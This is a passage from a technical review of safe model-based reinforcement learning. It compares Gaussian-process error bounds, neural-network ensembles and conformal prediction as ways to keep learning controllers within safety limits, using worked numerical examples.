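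Vignola and colleagues criticise such heuristics for giving up the original guarantee. Their method samples complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under every one, with a small margin. With enough functions, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics. On pendulum and cart-pole swing-up tasks, the method satisfied the constraint throughout training and came close to the best possible return.

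However, the proof needs a very large number of functions. For two state variables and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 162 functions if B = 2 and about 8 × 10⁴³ if B = 10. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller samples. A good prior model of the dynamics helps, because B then has to cover only the difference between that model and the true dynamics.

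### Kernels that are too smooth

Users usually choose the length scale that makes the observed data most likely. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that this is risky when data are scarce, because short and long length scales can fit the data almost equally well and the most likely value may be too long. The error bars then grow too slowly away from the data.

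Their remedy is to find a range of plausible length scales and to use the standard deviation σ′ that belongs to the shortest:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ g · (√β + 2‖y‖/s) · σ′(x)

Here √β is the usual scaling factor, and g² is the product of the ratios of the longest to the shortest length scale. If the plausible length scales range from 1 to 2, the error bar at distance 1 from a single observation is 0.80 before scaling, instead of 0.47. The term 2‖y‖/s covers the difference between the plausible models' mean predictions. With 100 observations of size 1 and s = 0.1, it is 200, which is far too large for a shield. Capone and colleagues therefore suggest replacing it with a smaller value if the models' predictions are similar.

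The Gaussian kernel can also be overconfident even with a reasonable length scale. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) explains that it treats local data as information about the whole function, so the error bars shrink even in large gaps in the data. For example, with a single noise-free observation at the edge of the data, the standard deviation of a prediction one length scale beyond it is 0.80. Adding two more observations, half a length scale and a full length scale behind the edge, reduces it to 0.57. The exponential kernel, the roughest of the common Matérn family, gives 0.93 in both cases because it allows the function to change direction immediately after the last observation.

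*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) measured how the choice of kernel affects error bars on a two-variable system. With Gaussian-type kernels, the model explained 91% of the variance, but its nominal 95% intervals contained only about 34% of the test points. A Matérn kernel raised coverage to 74.5% but made the predictions less accurate. Selecting the kernel by average accuracy would therefore have given worse error bars. Correcting the variance afterwards helps only in part. In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification* (2026), the best corrected intervals still fell well short of their nominal coverage when the kernel was badly wrong.

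### Kinks at observation bounds

A speed governor puts a kink in the dynamics, which violates the RKHS assumption for the Gaussian kernel for every finite norm bound B. For three inputs spaced r apart, with the middle one at a kink where the slope changes by c, the sum of the two outer values minus twice the middle value is c·r. For a function with norm B and α = ℓ = 1, this quantity is at most about 1.7·B·r² when r is small. B would therefore have to be at least about c/(1.7r), which grows without limit as r shrinks.

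The error bars depend on the positions of the data, so many observations around a kink in the dynamics make them narrow whether or not the prediction is right. If the agent has not reached the kink, a model that learned its length scale in the smooth interior extends the smooth pattern past it, with error bars based on the same length scale.

For a function of one variable, the exponential kernel's RKHS includes functions with kinks, but using this kernel gives the wider error bars in the example above. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety depends on a known Lipschitz constant instead of the RKHS norm. This assumption allows kinks but not the jump in velocity at mountain car's wall. Conformal prediction, which sets intervals from held-out errors, doesn't require a kernel.

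Goodall's mountain-car results are no test of this problem, since the printed equations describe only the valley and include no collision with the wall.

### Cost and caution

The computing time of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. Goodall's code can summarise the data with a smaller set of representative points, but Goodall still expects difficulties above about 20 state variables. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the kernel with a fixed set of trigonometric functions and keeps an error bound that holds at every input. For control from camera images, As and colleagues switched to an ensemble of neural networks, which lacks the RKHS guarantee.

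Wide error bars also restrict exploration. Suppose an agent can tolerate a prediction error of 0.5 and has one noise-free observation at the edge of its data, with α = ℓ = 1. With β = 2, it can go 0.25 beyond the edge before the interval becomes too wide, but with β = 10 it can go only 0.05. The β that the proofs require can therefore make learning very slow, which helps explain why implementations use smaller values.

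With a shield that only reacts to proposed actions, the agent collects data near the edge only by chance. ActSafe deliberately seeks out such data, as does the trigonometric method, which favours safe trajectories through uncertain states. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If a policy already meets this minimum while pursuing reward, the requirement does not change it. On the pendulum, their agent learned faster than ActSafe.

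*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent exploring in this way can reduce its uncertainty below a chosen tolerance in finite time without leaving the safe set. The agent's starting point still limits what it can learn. In the analysis of Vignola and colleagues, the safe policies can form separate groups, and an agent that changes its policy only in safe steps never reaches a group that has no safe path from its starting policies.

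## Neural network ensembles that keep away from uncertain states

Neural networks can learn from more transitions and more state variables than an exact Gaussian process can handle, but a single network's prediction does not show whether its training data included similar inputs. Several systems therefore train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same dynamics, and use their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. A shield can then keep the agent away from states where the networks disagree, but this works only if they disagree wherever their predictions are wrong.

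### How disagreement arises

Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) trained an ensemble by a method that was already common. Each network, or member, starts from different random weights and processes the stored transitions in a different random order. Training pushes all members towards the same predictions where there are data, but elsewhere their predictions depend largely on the starting weights and usually differ.

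As in MSSC, each member predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance estimates the noise in the environment, and the spread between the members' means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members are trained on data from the car at speeds up to 0.9. At v = 0.5 and a = 0.5, they predict next speeds of 0.549, 0.550, 0.550, 0.550 and 0.551, with a standard deviation of 0.0006. At v = 0.95 and a = 0.4, they predict 0.96, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.024. The average of 0.99 is within the speed limit, but one member's prediction of 1.03 exceeds it.

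A shield that requires every member to predict a legal speed would block this action, but one that checks only the average would allow it. The stricter rule can still fail when all five members predict too low. If each member is equally likely to predict too high or too low, independently of the others, this happens in one case out of 32, or about 3%. With seven members, the figure is 0.8%.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

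The errors of the members are often not independent. Write the prediction of member m as

(true value) + b + eₘ

where b is an error that all members share and eₘ is the part that differs between them. Adding members averages out the eₘ but leaves b unchanged. The spread between the members depends only on the eₘ, so it contains no information about b.

Suppose again that one unit of acceleration raises the car's speed by 0.10 at low speeds and by 0.13 near the limit. If all five members extend the low-speed effect beyond their data, they might predict speeds between 0.989 and 0.991 at v = 0.95 and a = 0.4. The real speed is 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.4 = 1.002. The standard deviation of the predictions is then as small as in the middle of the data, but the error is about 20 times as large and the car breaks the limit.

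Ensemble members can plausibly share errors at the edges of the input space because they have the same architecture and training data. If no transition in the data shows a speed governor taking effect, all members may extend the smooth pattern past the governor's limit. Faulty measurements also affect every member alike. Luo and Ma call it an open question how to obtain reliable error bars when inputs move away from the training data, and they use the ensemble as a heuristic.

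### CRABS and the learned barrier certificate

CRABS, the system of Luo and Ma, learns a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

1. At the starting state, h is at least zero.
2. At every unsafe state, h is negative.
3. If h is at least zero now, it is also at least zero at every next state that the model considers possible under the policy.

Then a system that starts where h ≥ 0 stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. For the car with the controller a = 0.8 − v, the function h(v) = 1 − v is such a certificate. From any speed up to 1, the next speed is at most 0.9 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.99.

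CRABS builds the first two conditions into the form of the function:

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s)

s₀ is the starting state, f is a neural network, and B is a handwritten function that is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. So h is about 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 at s₀ and negative at unsafe states, whatever f is. Only the third condition requires training. The program searches for states that violate it and adjusts f to remove the worst violations. The search keeps a finite set of candidate states, so it can miss some violations.

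During exploration, CRABS samples several actions from a noisy version of its policy and looks for one that every ensemble member predicts will keep the next state in the certified region. If none qualifies, the certified policy acts without noise. The region grows as new data reduce disagreement among the members, because the third condition then has fewer possible next states to cover.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two pendulum tasks with two state variables and two cart-pole tasks with four. The cart-pole tasks have the same limits and rewards as VELM's CartPoleMove and CartPoleSwing, so the best policies run close to the safety limit. CRABS, which started from a safe policy that earned little reward, had no violations in four training runs per task, while the other methods had dozens to hundreds. SAC had many violations but earned more than CRABS on both cart-pole tasks.

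The guarantee assumes calibrated dynamics, meaning the model's set of possible next states always contains the real one. In the program, this set consists of one point per ensemble member, and the real next state almost never coincides with any of them. In practice, the system needs h to be at least as high at the real next state as at the worst predicted one. The results suggest that this held on these small tasks, but no theorem ensures it. Luo and Ma kept the number of state variables low because larger systems need much more data for a good model.

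### Dyna-SAuR: uncertainty as a failure

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which keeps the agent out of uncertain regions even if all seven networks in its ensemble predict that they are safe. For each state-action pair, Dyna-SAuR separates epistemic uncertainty from noise and calculates how much entropy in the prediction comes from the epistemic part. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The pairs with entropy below a threshold form the certain set.

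Each round of training has three stages:

1. The ensemble learns from all real transitions so far.
2. A shield, which Eisele and colleagues call a safety filter, learns inside the model to avoid both unsafe states and exits from the certain set.
3. A control policy learns to collect reward behind the filter, in the model and for 40,000 steps in the real environment.

The new transitions reduce the disagreement near the border of the certain set. The set expands, and the next filter can allow more.

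In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat border and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1. The direction of u determines which side of the border is permitted, and its length determines how much the filter forbids. For a single action between −1 and 1, u = 0.25 permits all actions from −0.5 upwards, and u = −0.9 permits only those up to −0.8. Eisele and colleagues prove that every such border leaves some actions permitted, so the filter, unlike SPICE's shield, can always return an action. That action may be unsafe if the filter has learned the wrong border.

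The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step inside the safe and certain region. Leaving the region ends the simulated run with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for the discount factor γ = 0.99 that they used. A run that leaves after T steps has a total discounted reward of

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

This is −100 for an immediate exit, about 0 for an exit after 69 steps and close to 100 for a very long run. The formula also gives a lower bound on the expected time before an exit, based on the filter's expected reward. For example, an expected reward of 80 means at least 229 steps on average. The bound holds for the model, but it holds for the real system only as far as the model is accurate inside the certain set.

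A filter that forbade nearly everything could also earn a high reward, so training includes a small penalty on the length of u. Without this penalty, the cart-pole filter still worked, but the agent collected less reward. Many simulated runs start from states shortly before an earlier failure (10 to 50 steps on cart-pole). Removing both these starting states and the extra ones from successful runs increased the number of failures.

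### Dyna-SAuR on cart-pole and Walker

In the cart-pole task, the cart has to reach a goal at position 4.1 without passing the limit at 4.8 or letting the pole tilt by more than 0.42 radians, about 24°. The quickest way is to tilt the pole close to its limit and brake late. The initial data, which came from a controller that balances the pole, lay far from the goal, so the certain set had to grow before the agent could get there.

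Walker is a simulated two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six action variables. Its height must stay between 0.8 and 1.2, and its torso must stay within 0.9 radians of upright. If the robot jumps too hard, no action in the air can keep it below the height limit. The filter must therefore intervene before take-off, which is easier with its effective horizon of about 100 steps than with SPICE's horizon of five.

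Over ten random seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than every other method. On cart-pole, it failed at most once per seed and had the highest return of the three safety methods. On Walker, its return was level with that of PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of model without a safety mechanism, had a higher return on both tasks. Dyna-SAuR's return stopped improving on Walker, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is still limited in how efficiently it can expand the certain set in many dimensions.

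The failure counts exclude the initial data, which was collected without safety constraints. Cart-pole needed 30,000 initial steps and Walker needed four million, the same number as in 100 rounds of training. Walker needs more because the filter has to evaluate whole regions of a six-dimensional action space. At every second step of data collection, a random action replaced the controller's action. This helps the model separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state, which were not successfully separated in Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor data. An engineer without a simulator or suitable records would have to gather the initial data on the real machine, possibly with many failures.

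Eisele and colleagues also checked whether low disagreement meant low error. After each of the first five rounds, they compared the model with the real cart-pole on two slices of the state space, each a grid of 81 × 81 states with 32 actions per state. Every tested state-action pair in the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01, which is direct evidence that disagreement worked as a warning on this task. The region with small errors was considerably larger than the certain set, so disagreement also excluded many states where the model was accurate. But cart-pole has smooth dynamics, and they report no such check for Walker, where the feet hit the ground and the ensemble members are more likely to share an error.

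### Safety under every sampled model

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) requires a plan to satisfy the constraints under each of five networks. Each network predicts a tube, a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the future states, and every tube must end in a region that the system already considers safe. If no such plan exists, the system continues with the previous one. This happened in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in up to about 39% on a two-joint robot arm.

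If one network deviates from the rest, it imposes a wrong constraint and rules out safe actions. Larger ensembles reduced violations in a pendulum task but made the system more cautious. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20%, reduced violations about tenfold. Gronauer and colleagues note that the networks are accurate only where there are data, and that returning to the safe region keeps the agent near those data.

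Sampling-Based Safe RL, the method of Vignola and colleagues from the previous section, applies the same requirement to the whole policy it selects before each episode. If the limit on the expected total cost is 15 and five models predict costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30, the method rejects the policy because the fifth prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average of 13 does not.

The proof covers models drawn from a Gaussian process and requires at least one of them to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe under all initially plausible dynamics. The method lowers the cost limit by

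ζ · √n · T² · C / σ

where n is the number of state variables, T the length of an episode, C the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost then stays within the original limit in every episode.

This margin is hard to achieve for long episodes. With two state variables, 200 steps, costs up to 1 and noise of 0.01, a margin of 1 requires ζ to be about 0.0000002. The guarantee also applies to the average cost over episodes, so a policy that costs 0 in half of its episodes and 30 in the other half satisfies a limit of 15.

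The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. A version that planned with the mean prediction alone violated the constraint on both the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. In its runs without violations, the sampling method drew the next state independently at each step, which the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison, drawing complete functions from the prior gave similar returns and also caused no violations. Drawing new functions from the updated model caused small violations on cart-pole.

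### From sampled functions to a race car

For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replace the sampled functions with five neural networks and estimate the policy's cost separately under each. They describe this version as a heuristic without the theorem's guarantee, because it is possible that none of the five networks is close to the true dynamics.

They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that has to reach a goal behind tyres. The controller acts 60 times a second. Because the motors and the tracking system have delays, the model receives past measurements and actions as well as the latest measurement, 45 numbers in all. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 real transitions, about seven minutes of driving. The limit on kinetic energy lost in collisions was 15, which allowed light contact.

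Over 75 episodes and three seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit and the reward rose above that of the initial policy. A version that used only the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training. In simulation, the method stayed within its limits on five tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, in 25 runs per task. On cart-pole, five networks were enough for safety. Adding more kept the cost further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

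Sampling-Based Safe RL allows the agent to enter an uncertain state if the total cost stays low under every model, whereas Dyna-SAuR would try to keep the agent out. As described in the previous section, Sampling-Based Safe RL even requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty.

### SOOPER: returning to a conservative policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, which starts from a cautious prior policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy. If the sum reaches the cost limit, the agent follows the prior policy instead.

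Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the cost limit is 15, the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, and the model predicts another 5. In a region the data covers well, the penalty for uncertainty might be 1, so the total is 12 and the agent continues. Near the edge of the data, a penalty of 5 brings the total to 16, and the prior policy takes over.

The agent trains in a simulated environment where each run ends when the prior policy would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. This encourages the agent to avoid the switch whenever it can safely earn more itself. A bonus for uncertainty also leads it to collect informative data while it learns the task. ActSafe instead explores first and pursues the task's reward afterwards.

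The safety theorem guarantees that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires a calibrated model and a prior policy that is safe under all initially plausible dynamics. A second theorem shows that the average loss of reward per episode tends to zero, because the prior policy takes over less often as uncertainty shrinks.

The safety theorem's penalty for uncertainty can be very large. For γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.01 and costs up to 1, an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step adds about 59 to the predicted cost, while the highest possible discounted total cost is 100. The theorem also assumes that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated, which has not been proved for the estimate used in the experiments, the standard deviation between the neural networks' predictions.

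SOOPER satisfied the constraints on all five simulated tasks in which the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also controlled a cart-pole from camera images. Over five seeds on a real race car, it roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy from a physics simulator and satisfied the constraint.

### An agent already at the edge

The four systems differ in what they do when the agent reaches the edge of its data:

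| System | Response at the edge | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|
| CRABS | The certified policy acts if no sampled action passes the check | Less than SAC on both cart-pole tasks |
| Dyna-SAuR | The filter steers away from uncertain states, including safe ones | Less than Infoprop-Dyna on both tasks |
| Sampling-Based Safe RL | The policy chosen before the episode continues | Slightly less with more networks |
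| SOOPER | The prior policy acts if the pessimistic total reaches the limit | Less whenever the prior policy is worse than the learned one |

Dyna-SAuR's filter is most useful just inside the certain set. Its simulated training runs end as soon as they leave the set, so the filter never learns to bring the system back from outside. If a disturbance pushes the real system out, the filter still outputs an action, but it has to extrapolate from its training inside the set.

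SOOPER handles this better if the prior policy is safe from the state where it takes over. A policy that drives slowly from the starting line may not be able to stop a car that is already travelling fast, so the pessimistic cost estimate has to trigger the switch early enough. CRABS similarly depends on its certified policy. Sampling-Based Safe RL has no such switch during an episode, so its networks must predict the danger before the episode begins.

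None of these responses helps if the networks share an error. When all five predict 0.99 and the real speed is 1.002, CRABS can certify the next state, Dyna-SAuR counts it as certain, no model in Sampling-Based Safe RL predicts a violation, and SOOPER adds almost no penalty. The networks can learn from the recorded violation only when they next train, which is after the episode in Sampling-Based Safe RL and SOOPER but up to 40,000 steps later in Dyna-SAuR.

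## Conformal prediction and error bounds set from held-out data

Comparing an ensemble's predictions with real outcomes can reveal errors that all its networks share, which comparing the networks with each other cannot do. Conformal prediction turns this comparison into an error bound, using recorded transitions that the model did not train on. It works with any model, including a spline without error bars, and does not assume that the dynamics are smooth. However, its guarantee is an average over states, so a valid bound can still fail at every state near an edge.

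### From held-out errors to a bound

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, works as follows:

1. Divide the recorded transitions into a training set and a calibration set of n transitions.
2. Fit the dynamics model to the training set only.
3. For each calibration transition, compute the distance between the predicted and the real next state.
4. Choose a permitted miss rate α and sort the n errors. Take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
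5. Use this error as the bound ε.

With 1,000 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, ε is the 901st smallest error. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the calibration errors and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it is at most ε with probability at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. VELM's largest residual has no such guarantee because it comes from the training data.

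A lower miss rate requires more held-out errors, at least nine for α = 0.1 and at least 99 for α = 0.01. With fewer, k is larger than n and the bound is infinite.

### Average coverage and the edge

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 calibration transitions lie near an edge, and that the model's errors on these are all larger than its errors on the 950 interior transitions. For 90% coverage, split conformal prediction sets the bound at the 901st smallest error, which is an interior one. Coverage is then about 90% overall, but about 95% in the interior and zero near the edge.

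The shield theorems of SPICE and VELM require the error bound to hold with probability 1 − δ at every state the plan may reach, so average coverage of 90% is not enough. In the example, if a plan spends ten steps at the edge, the model's error can be expected to exceed the bound at all ten.

Raising the target to 99% makes ε the 991st smallest error, which covers 41 of the 50 edge transitions. But the shield then has to allow for an edge-sized error everywhere.

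Setting a separate bound for each region avoids this. For 90% coverage, the interior bound is the 856th smallest of 950 errors and the edge bound is the 46th smallest of 50. With only 50 errors, the edge bound's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points, compared with one point for a bound set from 1,000 errors. The user has to define the regions in advance, and the edge bound can still be too small for a badly modelled corner of its region.

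*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates by region and allows for some change in the data within each one. If the total variation distance between the old and new data is at most 0.05, the 95% quantile of the old errors still gives 90% coverage. At a distance of 0.1, the same coverage would require the 100% quantile, so the method gives no finite bound.

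Dividing the space more finely eventually leaves regions with fewer than nine transitions. A shield that keeps the agent away from the safety limit can also leave fewer than nine transitions in regions near that limit. Coverage at every state cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, because two errors almost never come from the same state in a continuous state space.

### ReCORS: bounds for whole trajectories

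Successive transitions in one drive are not exchangeable, because each starts where the last one ended. ReCORS therefore calibrates on whole trajectories, which are exchangeable if they start from independent random states and follow the same policy.

Ma and colleagues first train a neural dynamics model on data from random actions. In each later round, they collect new trajectories with the current policy and continue training. Errors in state variables that appear in the safety constraints count for more in training. Their cart-pole task limits the pole's angle to 0.2 radians and the cart's position to 2.4 metres. If each limit is written as two linear constraints, their formula gives a squared error in the pole's angle 36 times the weight of one in its angular velocity. The weights depend on the variable, not on where the state lies, so they do not specifically improve the fit near an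 edge.

A second network predicts an interval for each state variable from the current state and action. Training makes these intervals as small as possible while penalising coverage below a target. Intervals can shrink most when the transitions with the largest errors are left uncovered, so this objective can fail to cover the edge of the input space, just as a single quantile does. The policy learns to collect reward while keeping the predicted states, together with their intervals, inside the safe set. The number of steps over which it must do this grows during training.

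Ma and colleagues base the final guarantee on new trajectories rather than on the interval network. They fix the model and the policy, run 1,000 new trajectories and compare the real state at each step t with the model's prediction from the starting state alone. This measures the accumulated error directly, so they need no Lipschitz constant to bound its growth.

A trajectory stays within its bounds only if every step does. One way to ensure 90% coverage over 50 steps is to allow a miss rate of 0.1/50 = 0.002 per step, which makes each step's bound the second largest of the 1,000 errors at that step. For trajectories longer than 100 steps, 1,000 trajectories are too few to give a finite bound. The alternative is to take the largest weighted error in each trajectory and compute a single quantile of these maxima. Ma and colleagues used 100 trajectories to choose the weights and 900 to compute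 the quantile. In most tasks the two methods gave nearly the same result.

For verification, they took 2,000 new starting states and computed the share p for which the predicted states, widened by the bounds, contain no unsafe state. The probability that the real system stays safe is then at least

(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 83%, even if every starting state passes the check.

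The theorem assumes that the bounds have 90% coverage from every starting state, but conformal prediction provides this only on average over starting states. All the misses could fall on starting states that passed the check. Ignoring sampling error, the guaranteed probability is then p − 0.1 instead of 0.9p. For p = 0.5 these are 40% and 45%, but they are equal for p = 1, so the gap matters little for a policy that passes from nearly every start.

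Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five safe learning algorithms on seven tasks, using ten random seeds. On cart-pole, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while no other method had one beyond 20 steps (one second). RESPO and CRPO also had long guarantees on the drone tasks, but only because the drone hardly moved. On HalfCheetah, CRPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than ReCORS but had much weaker verified safety.

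The cart-pole result is weak evidence about the edges of the input space. Every run starts within 0.05 radians of upright, and the reward is the same at every permitted angle, so a policy gains no reward by approaching the limit. HalfCheetah is a harder test because its reward encourages running at the speed limit. In all seven tasks, the guarantee covers the finished policy but not violations during training.

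### When the policy changes

A new policy visits different states and takes different actions, so the model's errors may not resemble those in the calibration set. Updating the error bound ε can also cause this change, because the shield then permits different actions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such updates to safety margins can invalidate the guarantee.

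*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A variable x has to stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the wrong sign. The policy that collects the calibration data always applies u = −0.3, which makes x rise, so every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model's error is 1.34. A controller that uses this bound as its margin applies a u of about 1, which would raise x in the model but actually lowers it. Every run then exceeds the error bound and becomes unsafe.

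Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor model, which had the wrong sign for one motor, shows that such errors also occur in learned models.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change by weighting each calibration error by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the new policy spends 20% of its time at the edge instead of 5%, each of the 50 edge errors has a weight of 4, and each of the 950 interior errors has a weight of about 0.84. To reach 90% of the total weight, the bound must cover all the interior errors and about 25 edge errors, whereas the unweighted bound covered no edge errors.

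According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), coverage is valid if the weights are correct. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes how other researchers extended the method from a fixed change to a single round in which the new policy depends on earlier data, and then to many such rounds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the ratios usually have to be estimated, which can reduce coverage. If the old policy never reached the edge of the input space, the data contain no errors from there to reweight.

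Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead limit how much the margin can change the errors. If r is the current margin and q the bound measured under the current policy, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ · |r′ − r|

where κ is the most that the model's error can rise per unit of change in the margin. For r = 0.05, q = 0.03 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid r′ is 0.035. The extra 0.005 covers errors that the new policy might add. The method requires Lipschitz continuity, and the calculated κ grows exponentially with the length of the run.

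They tested this rule on a simulated robot in a maze of 17 round obstacles, where the model's error was largest close to the obstacles. The target was 90% coverage:

| Method | Coverage | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate after each round, without allowing for the change | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate and allow for the change | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the last method met the coverage target. None of the three caused a violation, so the maze experiment shows a loss of coverage but not a loss of safety.

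### Bounds that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction does not require exchangeability. After each step, it checks whether the latest error exceeded the bound and adjusts the miss rate used for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and λ is a learning rate. For α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next bound. A step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.005, so nine such steps offset one miss.

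Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the resulting guarantee. After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT)

If α₁ = 0.1, the miss rate can differ from its 10% target by up to 0.019 over the first 1,000 steps but by up to 0.19 over the first 100, so up to 29% of the first 100 steps could be misses. The guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including errors that arise as the policy changes.

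The bound can adjust only after the agent has observed an error. Suppose the car travels at 0.95 and the model predicts 0.99 for the next step, with a bound of 0.01 learned at lower speeds. The shield permits the action because 0.99 + 0.01 does not exceed the limit of 1. If the real speed is 1.002, the bound widens for the next step, but the violation has already happened. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) likewise distinguishes weighted methods, which use knowledge of a change to adapt in advance, from adaptive methods, which react afterwards.

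Adaptation also does not ensure long-run coverage at the edge. If a car reaches the edge once every ten steps, the bound can fail at every visit and hold at the nine steps in between. The adjustments then cancel, and the overall miss rate stays at its 10% target indefinitely.

### Adaptive shields in experiments

Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, apply the adaptive bound to the safety constraint instead of the whole state. They measure how far the model mispredicts the room left before the limit, so errors that do not affect the constraint do not widen the margin. In ten learning runs of 50 episodes on each of two tasks, a moving robot and a pendulum, the minimum room left was positive on average with all three model types tested. Learning starts from safe data collected beforehand.

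Their later system, SafeCARL, uses a model in which the next state depends linearly on the action, so that its shield can use a quadratic program, as SPICE's does. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, gave it inaccurate physical parameters to start with, such as a cart 50% too heavy. They repeated training 100 times with a permitted miss rate of 2% and counted the runs without a single violation:

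| Task | LC³, no safety constraint | Constraint without margin | SafeCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 98% |

On a scale where the limit is 0 and the centre of the safe set is 1, the lowest value in a cart-pole run averaged −0.013 without the margin and 0.042 with it. This is good evidence that the margin prevents violations close to the limit. The results are better than the guarantee requires, since a 2% miss rate would allow many misses over a training run. Most misses probably did no harm because the constraint also restricts how quickly the system may approach the limit.

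*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tests a shield on robots whose mass, friction and other properties change between episodes. The shield estimates the current dynamics from recent transitions and samples several actions from the policy. It keeps the actions whose predicted next state is safe even after subtracting the error bound, then chooses among the safest of them. If none qualifies, it takes the sampled action with the highest safety score.

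The tests covered four tasks with two robots each, and included properties outside the training range. Combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, the shield balanced reward and violations better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true properties as inputs. The shield had to check actions at 7% to 29% of steps.

If the error bound fails with probability at most δ and e accounts for steps at which no safe action is available, the theorem limits the average share of unsafe steps to δ + e(1 − δ). For δ = 0.02 and e = 0.05, this limit is 6.9%. Kwon and colleagues warn that such guarantees can create false confidence if the model's training data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

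ACoFi, a system by Huriot and colleagues, adapts the threshold at which a learned backup policy takes over. In two simulated driving tasks, it had fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. Huriot and colleagues call its guarantee soft and explain that early violations are the feedback that makes the filter more cautious. ACoFi gets this feedback by comparing the learned safety estimate for an action with the estimate for the state that follows, so it may record no error if both are too high.

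Planning over several steps delays the feedback further, because the system can check a ten-step prediction only after ten steps. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) therefore uses a separate threshold for each of ten overlapping predictions. In a simulated flight between obstacles in changing wind, its bound covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. A competing method had 50% coverage and hit an obstacle. With the model's learning turned off during the flight, coverage was still 94%, but the margin became too wide to fit through the gap between two obstacles. The flight was planned to last five seconds at 20 control steps per second. If the thresholds update at that rate, each one changes only about nine times, too few for a long-run guarantee to mean much.
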